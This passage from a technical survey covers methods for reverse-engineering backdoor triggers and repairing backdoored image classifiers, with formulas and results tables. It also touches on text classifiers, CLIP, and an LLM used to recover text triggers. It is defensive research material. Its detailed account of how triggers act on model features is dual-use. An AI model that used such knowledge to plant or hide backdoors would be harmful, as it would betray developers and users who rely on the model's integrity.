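*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents the first, FeatureRE. It splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer, so that $h(x)$ gives the features of image $x$ and $g$ turns features into class probabilities. Because a trigger works on any image, the researchers expected some features to take nearly the same values whenever it is present. In the road-sign model, the features that detect the yellow square should have nearly the same values on a stop sign in the snow as on a warning sign at dusk, while the other features vary with the scene. The features of triggered images then lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which some coordinates are fixed and the rest are free. The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models and found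 this pattern in most triggered images but not in clean ones.

FeatureRE searches for the transformation $T$ together with a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_{T,m}\;\mathcal L\Big(g\big((1-m)\odot h(x)+m\odot \bar a\big),\,y\Big),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the features $h(T(x))$ over the clean set and $y$ is the candidate class. The transformed images have to stay close to the originals, and the mask has to stay small. The third constraint is the new one: the masked features of the transformed images must have a small standard deviation. A network that added a different detail to each image would probably change different features each time and break this rule.

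FeatureRE reports a backdoor if putting the recovered values into the masked features makes the classifier assign more than 80% of clean images to the candidate class. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% over four datasets. The attacks included BadNets, WaNet, IAB, SSBA, SIG, photo filters and a clean-label attack. The method needs some correctly labelled images of every class. In the repair experiments, ten per class were enough to reduce average ASR to 0.26%.

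*UNICORN*, from largely the same researchers a year later, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a transformed version of the image:

$$\hat x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot\Delta\big).$$

The function $\phi$ converts the image into another form, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns it back into pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With a different $\phi$, a trigger that changes each image's pixels differently can become a fixed pattern in the new form. The researchers sort triggers by the form in which the attacker adds them: pixels for patches, Blended and SIG; signals for photo filters; abstract features for WaNet; and numerical precision for BPP.

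The defender doesn't know which $\phi$ to use, so UNICORN trains one network to act as $\phi$ and another to reverse it. Passing an image through both networks must return almost the same image, and the triggered image must be close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. The mask must also stay small in the transformed image, but a small mask there can still change every pixel once the image is turned back.

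The last constraint again concerns the late-layer features. UNICORN looks for a second mask $m'$, by default covering a tenth of the features, that makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal L\Big(g\big(m'\odot h(\hat x)+(1-m')\odot h(x')\big),\,y\Big).$$

Here $x'$ is a different clean image. For example, the defender might take a tenth of the features from a stop sign with a yellow square and the rest from an ordinary warning sign. If the selected features carry the backdoor, the model should still output "speed limit".

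UNICORN recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 95.60% in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, covering nine architectures and eight attacks: patches, Blended, SIG, three photo filters, WaNet and BPP. Like FeatureRE, it uses a small set of correctly labelled clean images and repeats the search for every class. The success rate shows that the recovered triggers work, but not that they match the attacker's. This matters more here than in a search for a patch, because UNICORN's two trained networks can produce far more kinds of trigger than a mask and a pattern can.

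BTI-DBF, from 2024, starts with the features that clean images need. As *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, sets out, its first step solves

$$\min_m\;\mathcal L\big(g(h(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal L\big(g(h(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big),$$

where $y$ is now the image's true class. The mask should keep the features that are useful for classifying clean images and leave out the rest, which may include those of the backdoor. In the second step, the defender trains a generator to alter images so that the useful features barely change and the others change as much as possible. Neither step requires a guess at the target class. If the search succeeds, most of the altered images should end up in one class, and that class is the target.

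However, the first step can score almost as well as possible with a mask that keeps every feature, which leaves none to treat as the backdoor's. The first loss is then low because the model works normally, and the second is high because the model has no features to use. *BAN* found that BTI-DBF could miss backdoors for this reason, and improved BTI-DBF's results by replacing the first step with its own version, which constrains the mask.

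BTI-DBF also needs more data than a small clean set provides. When testing a new attack, *Checkerboard* (2026) followed the original set-up and gave BTI-DBF 5% clean samples, which would be 2,500 images if the percentage refers to CIFAR-10's training set. Working with features also does not guarantee that a method can recover every kind of trigger. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch but not a Blended pattern, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a backdoor that FeatureRE and UNICORN could hardly detect.

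### Removing the target class's own features first

K-Arm guards against false triggers made of natural features by searching in the opposite direction. *UMA* (unlearning-based model ablation; Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) instead makes the model unlearn the candidate class before searching for a trigger.

To test "speed limit", the defender trains a copy of the road-sign model until it no longer recognises ordinary speed-limit signs. Pasting a digit or a red ring on a stop sign should then have little effect, but the yellow square should still work. The difficulty is to remove the class without removing the backdoor, since both act through the same class score. For candidate class $k$, UMA minimises

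$$\sum_{x\in D_k}\big|Z_k(x,\theta')-l_k\big|+\sum_{x\notin D_k}\mathcal L\big(f(x,\theta'),y\big)+\beta\sum_{x\notin D_k}\big\|Z(x,\theta')-Z(x,\theta)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $D_k$ contains the clean images of class $k$, $Z$ is the list of class scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and $\theta'$ are the copy's parameters. The target $l_k$ is the average score that the original model gives class $k$ on images of other classes. The copy therefore gives speed-limit signs about the same "speed limit" score as other signs. If the score were pushed lower, the trigger might not raise it enough. The other two terms keep the copy's behaviour on the remaining classes close to the original's, and UMA also freezes the first 40–50% of the layers.

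The defender then searches for a mask and pattern much as in Neural Cleanse, but adjusts the size penalty to keep the success rate between 60% and 90%. Finally, the defender trains a rough classifier from scratch on clean images and tests the recovered pattern on it. A pattern that exploits natural features should often fool this classifier too, but a planted trigger shouldn't. UMA flags a class only if its pattern is an outlier and fools the new classifier on less than 30% of images.

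Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the forgetting step by running the search with and without it, leaving out this final check in both cases. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | AUC with forgetting | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
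| Large patch, about 14% of the image | 88.8% | 68.8% |
| Composite, which combines existing benign features | 89.0% | 50.3% |
| Reflection, which adds a faint reflection | 86.1% | 59.4% |
| Photo filter | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Frequency-domain change | 90.0% | 53.6% |

The search still describes the trigger as a mask and a pattern in pixels, although three of these triggers look nothing like a patch. Forgetting apparently helps by making the clean alternatives worse, so that even a poor pixel approximation of the trigger stands out. Forgetting made little difference for photo filters, because the ordinary search already worked on them.

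The check with the second classifier reduced false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 24% of clean models to 6.4%, but raised the share of missed backdoors from 7.6% to 14.8%. The complete method was more accurate on traffic signs, averaging 96.2% compared with 89.4% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the number of classes matters. Forgetting one class out of 43 removes less of what the model has learned than forgetting one out of ten, so it may do less damage to the backdoor.

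The evaluation also used 1,000 models from a 2022 detection competition, half of which had backdoors. The organisers had made these backdoors hard to find by keeping each backdoored model close to a clean one. UMA had an average AUC of 91%, compared with 71.8% for Neural Cleanse. K-Arm flagged none of the models. UMA was also faster on a CIFAR-10 model, taking 195 seconds compared with 800 for Neural Cleanse and 333 for ABS.

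UMA is a poor fit for a defender with few images. Zhao and colleagues allow the defender the whole test set or part of the training set as clean data, and they train the second classifier on the test set. That classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but with two images per class it would hardly learn anything. Without it, the defender would have to accept far more false alarms.

### Working without gradients, class labels or pixels

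All of these searches use gradients, which require access to the model's parameters. A defender who can only send images to the model and see its outputs has to search by trial and error. DeBackdoor (2025) does this by repeatedly altering a candidate trigger and measuring how often the model then predicts the target class. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that the search doesn't get stuck. Each measurement takes a batch of queries, so the defender has to describe the trigger with fairly few adjustable numbers.

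An image encoder has no classes to search through, because it turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other developers use as input to their own classifiers. DECREE, from 2023, instead looks for a small patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding. A planted trigger should do this, because the attacker wants any later classifier to treat all triggered images alike. The search needs clean images but no labels. Synthesised triggers can also help repair such models. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, used them with a small clean set to remove backdoors from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, and kept over 90% of its clean accuracy.

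A gradient search can't adjust a text trigger gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel, because a word is either in a sentence or not. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) instead uses a large language model to rewrite sentences so that the suspect classifier gives the target label. The language model receives the classifier's loss, revises its own instructions and tries again. In one example, it identified the trigger as the meaningless word "cf". Retraining the classifier on the rewritten sentences with correct labels reduced average ASR over three datasets and four attacks from 93.29% to 14.29%. However, the defender in these experiments had the whole poisoned training set, and the language model began by reading examples from the target class, many of which contained the real trigger. This is a much easier setting than having only a few clean images and no idea what the trigger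 looks like.

The table lists what each method assumes about the trigger and the data it uses.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Data |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | Patch of known size and placement, but many patterns may work | 8,000 clean images on CIFAR-10 |
| SmoothInv | Patch that still works when the image is noisy | One clean image, plus others for testing the result |
| FeatureRE | Gives a few late-layer features nearly constant values | Small labelled clean set; ten images per class for repair |
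| UNICORN | Small mask and fixed pattern after a reversible transformation; a few features decide the answer | Small labelled clean set |
| BTI-DBF | Acts through features that clean images don't need | 5% clean samples |
| UMA | Still works after the model forgets the target class, but not on a separately trained model | Clean test set or part of the training set |
| DeBackdoor | Has a form that a few adjustable numbers can describe | A few clean images and the model's answers |
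| DECREE | Small patch that gives all images similar embeddings | Unlabelled clean images |
| BadLLM-TG | Wording or style that a language model can reproduce | The poisoned training set |

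## Repairing a model with synthesised inputs

A recovered trigger gives the defender something a clean set can't: images that the backdoored model gets wrong. The simplest way to use it is to paste it on some of the clean images, keep their true labels, and train the model on the result:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_m} \mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),y).$$

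Here $S$ is the part of the clean set that receives the trigger, and $\hat{x}$ is the image $x$ with the trigger on it. The formula differs from the attacker's only in the second sum, which uses the true label $y$ instead of the target class $t$.

### Why the true label and the clean images matter

The backdoored road-sign model gives "stop" a very low probability when a stop sign carries the yellow square, so training on an image of such a sign with the label "stop" produces a large gradient. Unlike in clean fine-tuning, the gradient also reaches the filters that detect the square, because the square activates them.

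The label "speed limit" would strengthen the backdoor, and "warning" would replace the square's link to "speed limit" with a new one. Only the true label trains the model to ignore the square, and recovery accuracy (RA) measures how well it does so.

It probably helps to put the trigger on some real speed-limit signs too. If every training image with a square shows some other sign, the model can lower its loss by treating the square as evidence against "speed limit". It might then misread a real speed-limit sign that has a square on it.

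The first sum protects the model's ordinary behaviour, which matters most when the recovered trigger is partly wrong. If the search has found a dog's nose instead of a planted patch, training on cats with dogs' noses, labelled "cat", makes the model give noses less weight. Also training on unaltered photographs of dogs limits the damage, because the model still has to recognise them.

### The repair in Neural Cleanse

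Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of 10% of the training data, put the recovered trigger on a fifth of it, and trained the model on the sample for one pass. For traffic signs, the sample was about 3,500 images, or 82 per class. For PubFig, a small face dataset, they used the whole training set.

They also ran the repair with the attacker's real trigger, and with clean images alone. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the real trigger in each case.

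| Model | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack (square) | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
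| Faces, Trojan Attack (watermark) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the four BadNets models, nearly all of the repair came from using the trigger, and the recovered trigger worked almost as well as the real one. The two Trojan Attack results are much weaker evidence about trigger recovery, because clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor.

Clean accuracy (ACC) fell most on traffic signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%. Training on clean images alone lowered it slightly more, to 92.02%, so the synthesised images don't seem to have caused the loss. Wang and colleagues didn't measure RA, although training with true labels should raise it.

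Repairing a model with one recovered trigger may leave other backdoors in place. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same class, each a white square in a different position, one round of search and repair removed only one of them. After three rounds, all nine had success rates below 5%.

Wang and colleagues also tried pruning. They compared each neuron's output on clean images with its output on the same images carrying the recovered trigger, then removed neurons, starting with those that differed most, until the model no longer responded to the recovered trigger. On traffic signs, they had to prune about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, which lowered ACC by 5.06 points. Although 1% of the neurons were enough to cause the misclassification, others could evidently cause it once those were removed. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better on all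 four BadNets models, bringing ASR below 1% and lowering ACC by less than 0.8 points.

Pruning failed on a Trojan Attack model. With 30% of the neurons removed, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender, who can test only the recovered trigger, would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded. Fine-tuning works better with an inaccurate recovered trigger because it can also change weights that the trigger doesn't help locate. Later pruning methods use gradients instead of activation differences, but they still depend on the recovered trigger in the same way.

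### BAERASER and gradient ascent

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, tried to run the attack in reverse. Their method, BAERASER, recovers a range of triggers for each class with MESA's generators and keeps those that work often enough. It then changes the model's parameters to raise the loss on the link between trigger and target class. In its simplest form, this means minimising

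$$-\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),t).$$

The formula pushes the probability of "speed limit" down whenever the square is present, but it has no natural stopping point because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.5% raises the loss as much as lowering it from 100% to 50%. Training can therefore keep changing the parameters long after the backdoor has stopped working, and the model also loses its ability to classify ordinary images.

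BAERASER therefore adds two brakes:

$$\alpha\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y)-\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),t)\big]+\beta\sum_k \omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta_{0,k}|.$$

The first safeguard is ordinary training on clean images. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\omega_k$, for moving each parameter $\theta_k$ away from its original value $\theta_{0,k}$. The weight is the size of the clean loss's gradient with respect to that parameter, divided by the number of clean images, so the penalty is stronger for parameters that affect the clean loss more. The method recalculates these weights at every step.

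The ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ strongly affects both ACC and ASR. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan Attack backdoor, a very weak penalty ($\beta/\alpha=0.001$) reduced ASR to 4.36% but also lowered ACC from 84.15% to 62.81%. With $\beta/\alpha=100$, ACC was 75.63%, but ASR was still 30.39%.

Liu and colleagues gave every method 5% clean data, which by their definition is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The averages below cover three attacks and three trigger sizes.

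| Method | CIFAR-10: ASR | ACC | CIFAR-100: ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.26% | 83.92% | 99.17% | 54.78% |
| Fine-Pruning | 54.15% | 70.70% | 65.64% | 44.98% |
| NAD | 29.17% | 69.49% | 32.88% | 32.41% |
| Fine-tuning with recovered triggers | 45.49% | 71.07% | 49.32% | 45.34% |
| BAERASER | 8.18% | 74.71% | 7.68% | 48.28% |

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues claim an average ASR reduction of 99% over four datasets, but their results tables show about 95 percentage points. The average loss of accuracy is below five points only because the other two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, are easy; on CIFAR-10 the loss is over nine points. They also tried smaller clean sets and report that 1%, or 500 images, could still lower ASR by up to 98%.

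The comparison with fine-tuning on recovered triggers is the most informative, because both methods start from synthesised triggers. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an average ASR of about 10% and BAERASER about 6%. Against the Trojan Attack, fine-tuning left 58% and BAERASER 8%. The 58% is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on clean images alone nearly removed the Trojan Attack from their face models. The datasets, networks and triggers all differed, however, and these differences may affect how well fine-tuning works against the same attack.

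BAERASER's loss doesn't use the true label of a triggered image, so it can be low even when the model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues show some examples in which the model returned to the right class within eight steps, but they report only attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy (ACC), so it isn't clear how often this happened.

### i-BAU and one worst-case pattern

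The repairs so far first recover a trigger and then train against it. The defender can also alternate between the two, always training against whatever pattern does most damage to the current model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, express this as

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta,\theta),y_i).$$

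The defender adds the same pattern $\delta$ to every clean image, as an attacker would add a fixed trigger. They search for the pattern that most lowers the probability of the true labels, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or assume there is only one. The pattern can have any form as long as its size stays within the bound $C$.

An obvious approach is to find a pattern that makes the model misclassify images, train the model on it for one step, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing search for universal patterns, and found that ASR fell slowly and erratically and varied widely between runs. One reason they give is that the search combines patterns computed for individual images, which can cancel each other out. The other is that the usual justification for alternating between search and training requires each search to find the true maximum,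 which is unrealistic for a neural network.

Their algorithm, i-BAU, takes into account that the worst pattern changes when the model does. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss above and $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern found for parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\big(\nabla_\theta\delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta).$$

The first term treats the pattern as fixed, and the second estimates how the pattern will shift in response to the repair. At an exact maximum inside the bound, $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the second term disappears, so it matters only when the search has stopped before reaching the maximum. i-BAU computes the shift from second derivatives of the loss, with a formula that strictly holds only where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero. Zeng and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough, as it is in other optimisation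 methods that use second derivatives.

Zeng and colleagues report that i-BAU was more than 13 times faster than the fastest competing method against attacks with one target class, and that it still worked with only 100 clean images, when every competitor failed. Later tests by other researchers, described below, found much less favourable results with similar numbers of images.

i-BAU assumes that the trigger is close to one fixed pattern added to every image. A yellow square only roughly fits this description, because it overwrites pixels, and WaNet and IAB fit it much less well.

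### SAU and a separate change for each image

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), from 2023, drops the requirement that one pattern work on every image. Without that requirement, a defender could use ordinary adversarial training, which finds the worst small change to each image and trains the model to resist it. This would cover any trigger within the size limit, but resisting all these changes lowers accuracy, and most of them have nothing to do with the backdoor.

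*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU), by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, uses the original backdoored model to narrow the search. Suppose this model classifies a stop sign with the square as "speed limit". If the partly repaired model does the same, the backdoor still works. If the repaired model outputs "stop" or even "warning", the trigger has failed. SAU therefore looks for image changes that lead both models to the same wrong class.

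For each clean image, it searches for a changed version $\tilde{x}$ that raises the loss of both models and keeps their outputs similar. If the original model assigns $\tilde{x}$ to a wrong class $\tilde{y}$, the repair minimises

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y)-\lambda_2\log\big(1-f_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x},\theta)\big).$$

The second term falls as the repaired model gives less probability to the original model's wrong answer. Unlike fine-tuning on stamped images, this term doesn't train the model to give the right answer.

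With 5% of the training data, SAU lowered the average ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.91% to 2.51%, while ACC fell only from 91.04% to 90.41%. RA averaged 79.69%, the highest of the seven methods compared. For Blended, however, RA was only 64.89% and ASR was 6.14%, so about 29% of triggered images were assigned to neither the true class nor the target class. For SIG, about 40% were. This is consistent with a loss that only requires the prediction to differ from the original model's, though the trigger may also have made some images hard to recognise.

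The shared search helps most on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training left the Blended attack with an ASR of 38.03%, while SAU reduced it to 1.02% and kept ACC about five points higher.

SAU still assumes that the trigger is smaller than the largest change it searches for. Wei and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.172, and SAU reduced its ASR to 1.02%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average was 0.348, and the ASR was still 85.75% after the repair. A defender could raise the limit but wouldn't know how far, and a larger limit allows more changes unrelated to the backdoor.

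### The neural polarizer

In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues insert one small layer into the network and train it, leaving the original parameters unchanged. They call the layer a neural polarizer, after the optical filter that lets through light waves with one orientation and blocks others.

The new layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by normalisation. At each position in the image, it replaces the outputs of the previous layer's filters with weighted mixtures of those outputs. It initially passes everything through unchanged, but training can make it cancel the combination of outputs that represents the yellow square while letting through those that represent the word STOP.

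The defender has no triggered images, so the method makes substitutes. For each clean image, it takes the most probable wrong class $y'$ as the suspected target and finds a small change $\delta$ that pushes the image towards that class. The layer's loss is then

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}(x,y)-\lambda_2\log\big(1-p_{y'}(x+\delta)\big)-\lambda_3\Big[\log p_y(x+\delta)+\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

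where $p_k$ is the probability that the extended model gives to class $k$. The first term protects clean images. The second lowers the probability of the suspected target, and the third raises that of the true class above every other. Unlike SAU and BAERASER, the polarizer therefore trains the model to give the right answer on the altered images.

With 5% clean data, the average attack success rate (ASR) of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.17% to 1.62%, and accuracy (ACC) fell from 92.95% to 90.75%. Aiming the image changes at a particular class helped against the low-frequency attack (LF), which had an ASR of 0.21% with the full method but 17.24% when the changes could cause any error.

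Zhu and colleagues also tested smaller clean sets. SSBA, one of the attacks in the table, hides a different faint pattern in each image. ANP, the pruning method described earlier, uses no synthesised images.

| Attack | Clean images | i-BAU: ASR | ACC | ANP: ASR | ACC | Polarizer: ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 7.74% | 65.41% | 5.50% | 91.53% | 1.38% | 87.58% |
| BadNets | 50 | 22.10% | 64.60% | 1.52% | 85.57% | 0.20% | 86.91% |
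| SSBA | 500 | 17.73% | 84.21% | 28.67% | 92.06% | 0.43% | 90.48% |
| SSBA | 50 | 98.37% | 67.48% | 22.28% | 88.31% | 8.97% | 89.48% |
| LF | 500 | 19.34% | 83.91% | 46.70% | 92.74% | 0.99% | 90.21% |
| LF | 50 | 99.31% | 70.26% | 18.77% | 89.99% | 10.83% | 88.18% |

Fifty images amount to five per class. i-BAU retrains the whole network and loses a lot of accuracy with so few, while the polarizer has only one layer to fit. Even with 250 images, i-BAU failed against LF, with an ASR of 99.42%. This contrasts with Zeng and colleagues' claim about 100 images, though the attacks and settings were different.

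These comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. The SAU and polarizer papers share several researchers, and both used BackdoorBench, the same network and 5% clean data. But after Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack had an ASR of 99.26% in one paper and 10.17% in the other. Results for both methods were also less favourable in the independent benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, which lists the polarizer as NPD, than in their own papers.

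The polarizer is based on the assumptions that a small change towards the most likely wrong class affects the network much as the trigger does, and that one layer can separate the trigger's effect from useful features. Zhu and colleagues found that this separation worked better late in the network, and that accuracy fell when they put the layer near the start.

Methods that don't search each class separately are also much faster on datasets with many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse took almost 12 hours, compared with 15 minutes for i-BAU and under six for the polarizer.

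### Reconstructing the trigger's effect in the last layer

A trigger can change the model's answer only through the features that reach the final layer, however it alters the pixels. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the change that the trigger causes in those features instead of trying to recover an image pattern.

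Let $z_i$ be the list of features that the network computes for clean image $i$. The final layer multiplies it by a weight vector $w_k$ to get the score of each class $k$, ignoring a constant. For every class, the method finds the smallest shift $s_k$ that would move all the clean images into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(z_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k.$$

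This resembles the search in Neural Cleanse, but over features instead of pixels. It is far easier to solve because the final layer is linear, so any solution that can't be improved by a small step is the best one overall. A search over pixels can get stuck at a worse solution. There is only one condition per rival class $j$, set by the clean image that is hardest to move.

The target class should need an unusually small shift, so Iwahana and colleagues score each class by subtracting the mean shift length from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 in six attacks, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. They set the threshold at −2 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but at −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where a clean model reached −2.45. A single threshold couldn't work for every dataset. The one for Tiny-ImageNet would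 never flag a class on CIFAR-10, because with ten classes a score calculated this way can't be lower than −3.

The defender then repairs the model in the usual way, by fine-tuning it. For target class $p$, the model is trained to predict the true label for both the clean features $z_i$ and the shifted features $z_i+s_p$. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the shifted examples.

The table compares the results with those of SAU and FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that doesn't use a trigger. Each method used 5% of the training data, and the figures are averages over six attacks.

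| Setting | No repair: ASR | ACC | FT-SAM: ASR | ACC | SAU: ASR | ACC | Latent shift: ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71% | 93.73% | 2.02% | 92.86% | 1.14% | 89.96% | 2.43% | 92.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54% | 92.20% | 6.46% | 90.25% | 2.59% | 88.15% | 1.73% | 89.40% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 98.95% | 94.23% | 34.09% | 94.57% | 0.09% | 92.85% | 2.39% | 93.94% |

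The method's main strength is consistency. FT-SAM was slightly better on the smaller CIFAR-10 network but failed to remove several attacks on the traffic-sign dataset. Iwahana and colleagues say that their method's overall score on traffic signs was substantially higher than those of competing methods, but in their table SAU scores slightly higher, at 98.62% against 98.00%. They also chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset, with values from 0.1 to 2, and didn't report RA.

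The method assumes nothing about how the trigger looks, and it worked on WaNet and IAB as well as on patches. But it does assume that the trigger shifts the features of every image slightly and in roughly the same way. It also assumes a single target class, because no class would stand out in an all-to-all attack.

### Subtracting the backdoor and checking the mask

Abdelraheem and colleagues, who repaired CLIP with synthesised triggers, worked on the parameters directly. The defender first trains a copy of the backdoored model on triggered images so that its response to the trigger grows stronger. The difference between the copy's parameters $\theta_b$ and the original parameters $\theta$ gives a direction in weight space associated with the backdoor. The defender then moves the original model the opposite way:

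$$\theta'=\theta-\lambda(\theta_b-\theta).$$

If the copy takes only one training step, this is equivalent to one step of gradient ascent on the loss for the link between trigger and target, as in BAERASER. With more steps, training converges as the copy learns the link, so the direction doesn't grow without limit, and the defender can try different values of $\lambda$ without retraining.

The researchers compared directions obtained with the attacker's real trigger and with reverse-engineered triggers. A defender has only the reverse-engineered triggers, which help only if they change the parameters in much the same direction as the real one. The subtraction also assumes that this direction has little to do with the model's other abilities. If it overlaps with them, removing the backdoor also removes some of those abilities.

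*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) both to recover a trigger and to repair the model. LoRA freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each one. If trigger recovery fails, leaving a mask spread over the image instead of concentrated in a patch, the method fine-tunes the model with clean images alone.

This avoids training the model against a pattern that may be unrelated to the attack. But a trigger that covers the whole image, such as Blended, could also produce a diffuse mask. The defender would then have only clean fine-tuning, which gives uneven results.

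## Pruning with a backdoor variant of every clean image

The repairs described so far search for a trigger or make substitutes for triggered images as they go. The gradient-pruning method that Dunnett and colleagues published in 2024 instead assumes that the defender already has a triggered copy of every clean image, called a backdoor variant, and uses these copies to choose which filters to prune.

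### The two assumptions

Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender has the usual small set of clean, correctly labelled images and can produce triggered images with any suitable synthesis method. They cite BAERASER, ABS and SmoothInv as examples of such methods. They conclude that the defender has a variant of each clean image "incorporating the adversary's trigger".

That conclusion goes further than the cited methods. BAERASER learns a range of patches that work, ABS builds a pattern that excites one suspicious neuron, and SmoothInv finds a pattern from a single image. Each may find a pattern that sends images to the target class, but it may not be the attacker's trigger. Dunnett and colleagues concede that their method doesn't apply where "faithful synthesis of backdoor inputs is not feasible", and leave this limitation to future work. They don't define "faithful" or explain how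 a defender could check whether a synthesis is faithful.

Abdelraheem and colleagues distinguish a "trigger-known" defender, who has identified an attack and holds a few examples of it, from a "trigger-unknown" one, who has only clean images. If a car misread a stop sign and its camera recorded the yellow square, the manufacturer could paste that square on its clean photographs. A recorded example helps much less against IAB because, as Dunnett and colleagues explain in their survey, its designers made each image's pattern not work on other images.

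### How gradients choose the filters

The method starts from the loss on the variants, with their true labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_u(\theta)=\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}_i,\theta),y_i).$$

This loss is the second sum in the fine-tuning formula of the previous section, now with a trigger on every image. At this stage the defender computes the gradient of the loss only to see which filters affect the loss most, not to minimise it.

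For filter $i$ in layer $l$, the score is the mean absolute gradient of its weights,

$$\xi_{l,i}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_{l,i}}\mathcal{L}_u\|_1}{n_{l,i}},$$

where $n_{l,i}$ is the number of weights. Suppose one filter looks at 64 maps through a 3 × 3 window, which gives it 576 weights, and the absolute values of its gradient add up to 2.88. Its score is 2.88 / 576 = 0.005. Another filter looks at 64 maps one pixel at a time, so it has 64 weights, and its gradient adds up to 1.28. Its score is 0.02, and the defender prunes it first, although its total is less than half as large. Without the division, filters with many weights would tend to go first simply because they have more terms to add up.

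After pruning each filter, the defender measures clean accuracy (ACC) and the loss on the variants, using validation images that were not used to compute the scores. Pruning continues until accuracy falls below a chosen threshold $\alpha$ or the loss on the variants has not improved for $P_p$ rounds in a row. With two samples per class (2 SPC) on CIFAR-10, the accuracy check is very rough, but the loss changes smoothly and should be somewhat more informative.

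Finally, the defender fine-tunes the pruned model on all the clean training images and their variants, with true labels, until the validation loss hasn't improved for $P_t$ passes. This recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Fine-tuning can also change the fully connected layers, which pruning doesn't touch.

Dunnett and colleagues argue that filters with large gradients contribute most to the misclassification. They remove these filters instead of adjusting them because they think the attack sets the filters' weights in a way that training on little data can't correct. They present the gradient criterion as theoretically grounded but don't derive it.

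A large gradient shows that small changes to a filter would change the loss, which is not quite the same as showing that the filter causes the error. To a first approximation, setting a filter's weights to zero changes the loss by

$$-\,\theta_{l,i}\cdot\nabla_{\theta_{l,i}}\mathcal{L}_u,$$

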